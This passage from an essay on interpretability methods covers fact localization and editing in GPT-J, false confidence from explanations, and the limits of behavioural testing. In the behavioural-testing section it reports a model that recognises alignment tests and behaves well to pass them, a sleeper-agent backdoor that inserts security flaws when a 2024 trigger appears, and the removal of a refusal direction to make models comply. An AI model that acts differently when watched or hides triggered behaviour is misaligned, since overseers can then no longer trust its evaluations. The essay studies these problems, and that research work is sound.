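Gao cites models trained to have few internal connections as evidence of progress. Researchers can explain some of these models' behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the indirect object circuit has over two dozen heads of 64 channels each. But these are new models, built to be easy to read. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, and takes this as a reason to keep improving. A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large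 model in mind, and that even partial understanding is hard to achieve because spare components take over from damaged ones.

Joshi and colleagues make a narrower objection, which seems to me harder to answer. They argue that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal.

Their example is the probes that failed on unfamiliar data. The data used to build the probes hadn't determined which features would carry over. Google DeepMind's team accepts part of the criticism, since it warns that a lie detector could do well on a test by catching only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It also describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several rather than a mistake.

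### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often hope that finding where a model stores something will tell them where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as that Paris is in France. For each fact, they used activation patching, with noise added to the subject's name, to estimate where the model stored it. They then edited a layer's weights to make the model give a false answer, and compared the edit's success with that estimate.

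The size of the patching effect was a poor guide to where edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between patching effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding information about where the fact seemed to be raised this only to 94.8%.

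One reason is that the edits worked almost everywhere. At every layer tested except the last, they achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible change, so location had little variation to predict. If an edit succeeds at nearly any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there, though this is a common argument. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this inference.

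Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task that resembled the location test more closely. In the closest one, they edited the model to recover the true answer from a noisy prompt. Location then predicted success to some extent, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better.

Later work suggests that an edit that succeeds on the original question may not have changed the fact more generally. Joshi and colleagues cite findings that some edits fail on rephrased questions and that several edits don't combine reliably. However, internal findings do sometimes guide changes. Researchers who found a refusal direction correctly predicted that removing it would make models comply with requests they normally refuse. The lesson from GPT-J is to try the same edit in other places before attributing its success to the location.

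### False confidence

A wrong explanation can do more harm than no explanation if it persuades people to stop checking. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatic descriptions of features scored well even on random structure. A researcher who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt the descriptions. McDermott's warning about names applies to such descriptions too.

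Relying on these explanations is more dangerous when someone has to make a decision based on them. Each analyst in Mahale's study could have reported a clear conclusion about GPT-2 without knowing that other reasonable settings led to a different one. A company might release a model because a deception feature stayed inactive during testing, even though the feature had only responded to stories about liars.

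There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Barez and colleagues point out that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Researchers could test it by giving some auditors an internal explanation and others only behavioural results, then comparing the two groups' accuracy and confidence. The explanation would be harmful if it raised confidence more than accuracy.

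### The cost of relying on behaviour alone

Behavioural tests can create false confidence too. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

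The change might partly have been a side effect of disturbing the model, as Google DeepMind's team acknowledges. A behaviourist could also reply that the tests needed to be more realistic. More realistic tests would help, but the team thinks it will be very hard to keep making ones that capable models can't recognise. The case supports having access to activations more than it supports explaining them in detail, because the researchers got their direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of the mechanism.

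Barez and colleagues describe a more extreme example, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training against attempts to trigger it often taught the model to hide it better. A simple probe later detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active. But researchers had planted this fault, which makes it a much easier case than an unknown one.

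Test scores can mislead even when a model isn't reacting to being tested. If the test questions appeared in its training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of the questions in that data can inflate a score. Behavioural tests also do little to help researchers remove one ability without damaging others.

Internal methods require access to a model's activations, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models. Behavioural tests avoid this problem. If a developer updates a model after release, both kinds of evidence describe a version that no longer exists.

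### How to state a causal claim about a refusal

Many of these costs would be smaller if researchers stated exactly what they were claiming. Lin and Liu ask for the type of claim, the strategy behind it, its assumptions, a way to test them, and what would follow if they failed. Joshi and colleagues add that researchers should say which rival explanations their evidence leaves open. Suppose someone suspects that the words "blow up" make a model refuse harmless questions by moving its activations along a refusal direction r. They could set out the claim in five steps:

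1. **Type of claim.** This is a claim about the average effect of an intervention on a set of prompts. It doesn't say that r is the only cause, or that it caused the balloon refusal in particular.
2. **Intervention.** Write 100 pairs of harmless questions that differ only in one alarming phrase, such as "blow up" and "fill up". In each run on the alarming version, set the activation's component along r to its value from the milder version, leave the rest alone, and count refusals.
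3. **Assumptions.** The change doesn't open an unused path, the paired questions ask for the same thing, and a reply that isn't a refusal is a real answer and not nonsense. To check these, patch the whole layer, have people compare the questions, and read the replies.
4. **Rival explanations.** The direction might represent uncertainty about what the user wants, in which case the same change should also reduce requests for clarification on vague questions that contain nothing alarming. Or it might affect only the opening apology, in which case the model should drop the apology but still give no instructions.
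5. **Possible refutation.** Before running the experiment, decide what result would count against the claim. For example, withdraw it if refusals fall no further than they do after an equally large change along a random direction.

If patching the whole layer has no effect but changing r does, the researcher should keep only the weaker claim that changing r can control refusals. Even if the checks succeed, the stronger claim covers only questions like those in the 100 pairs.

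The same steps work for claims about training data, beliefs or written reasons, but each kind of claim needs a different intervention. The uses of a successful claim depend on the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | What it helps predict | What it helps change | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and training history | How often similar models will refuse after similar training or prompts | The wording of prompts and the replies used in training | Conditions nobody tried, or tests that the model recognises |
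| Internal mechanisms | Mistakes on new prompts that use the same components | Activations or weights, without retraining the whole model | Prompts that use other components, or edits that open unused paths |
| Beliefs, desires and intentions | How several behaviours will shift together when the model gets new information or a new goal | The information or goal in the prompt, or an internal representation of it | Models that respond inconsistently, or descriptions loose enough to fit any result |
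| The model's written reasoning | The answer to a task that requires written intermediate steps | The steps themselves, before the model answers | Influences that the text omits, or tasks the model can do without writing |
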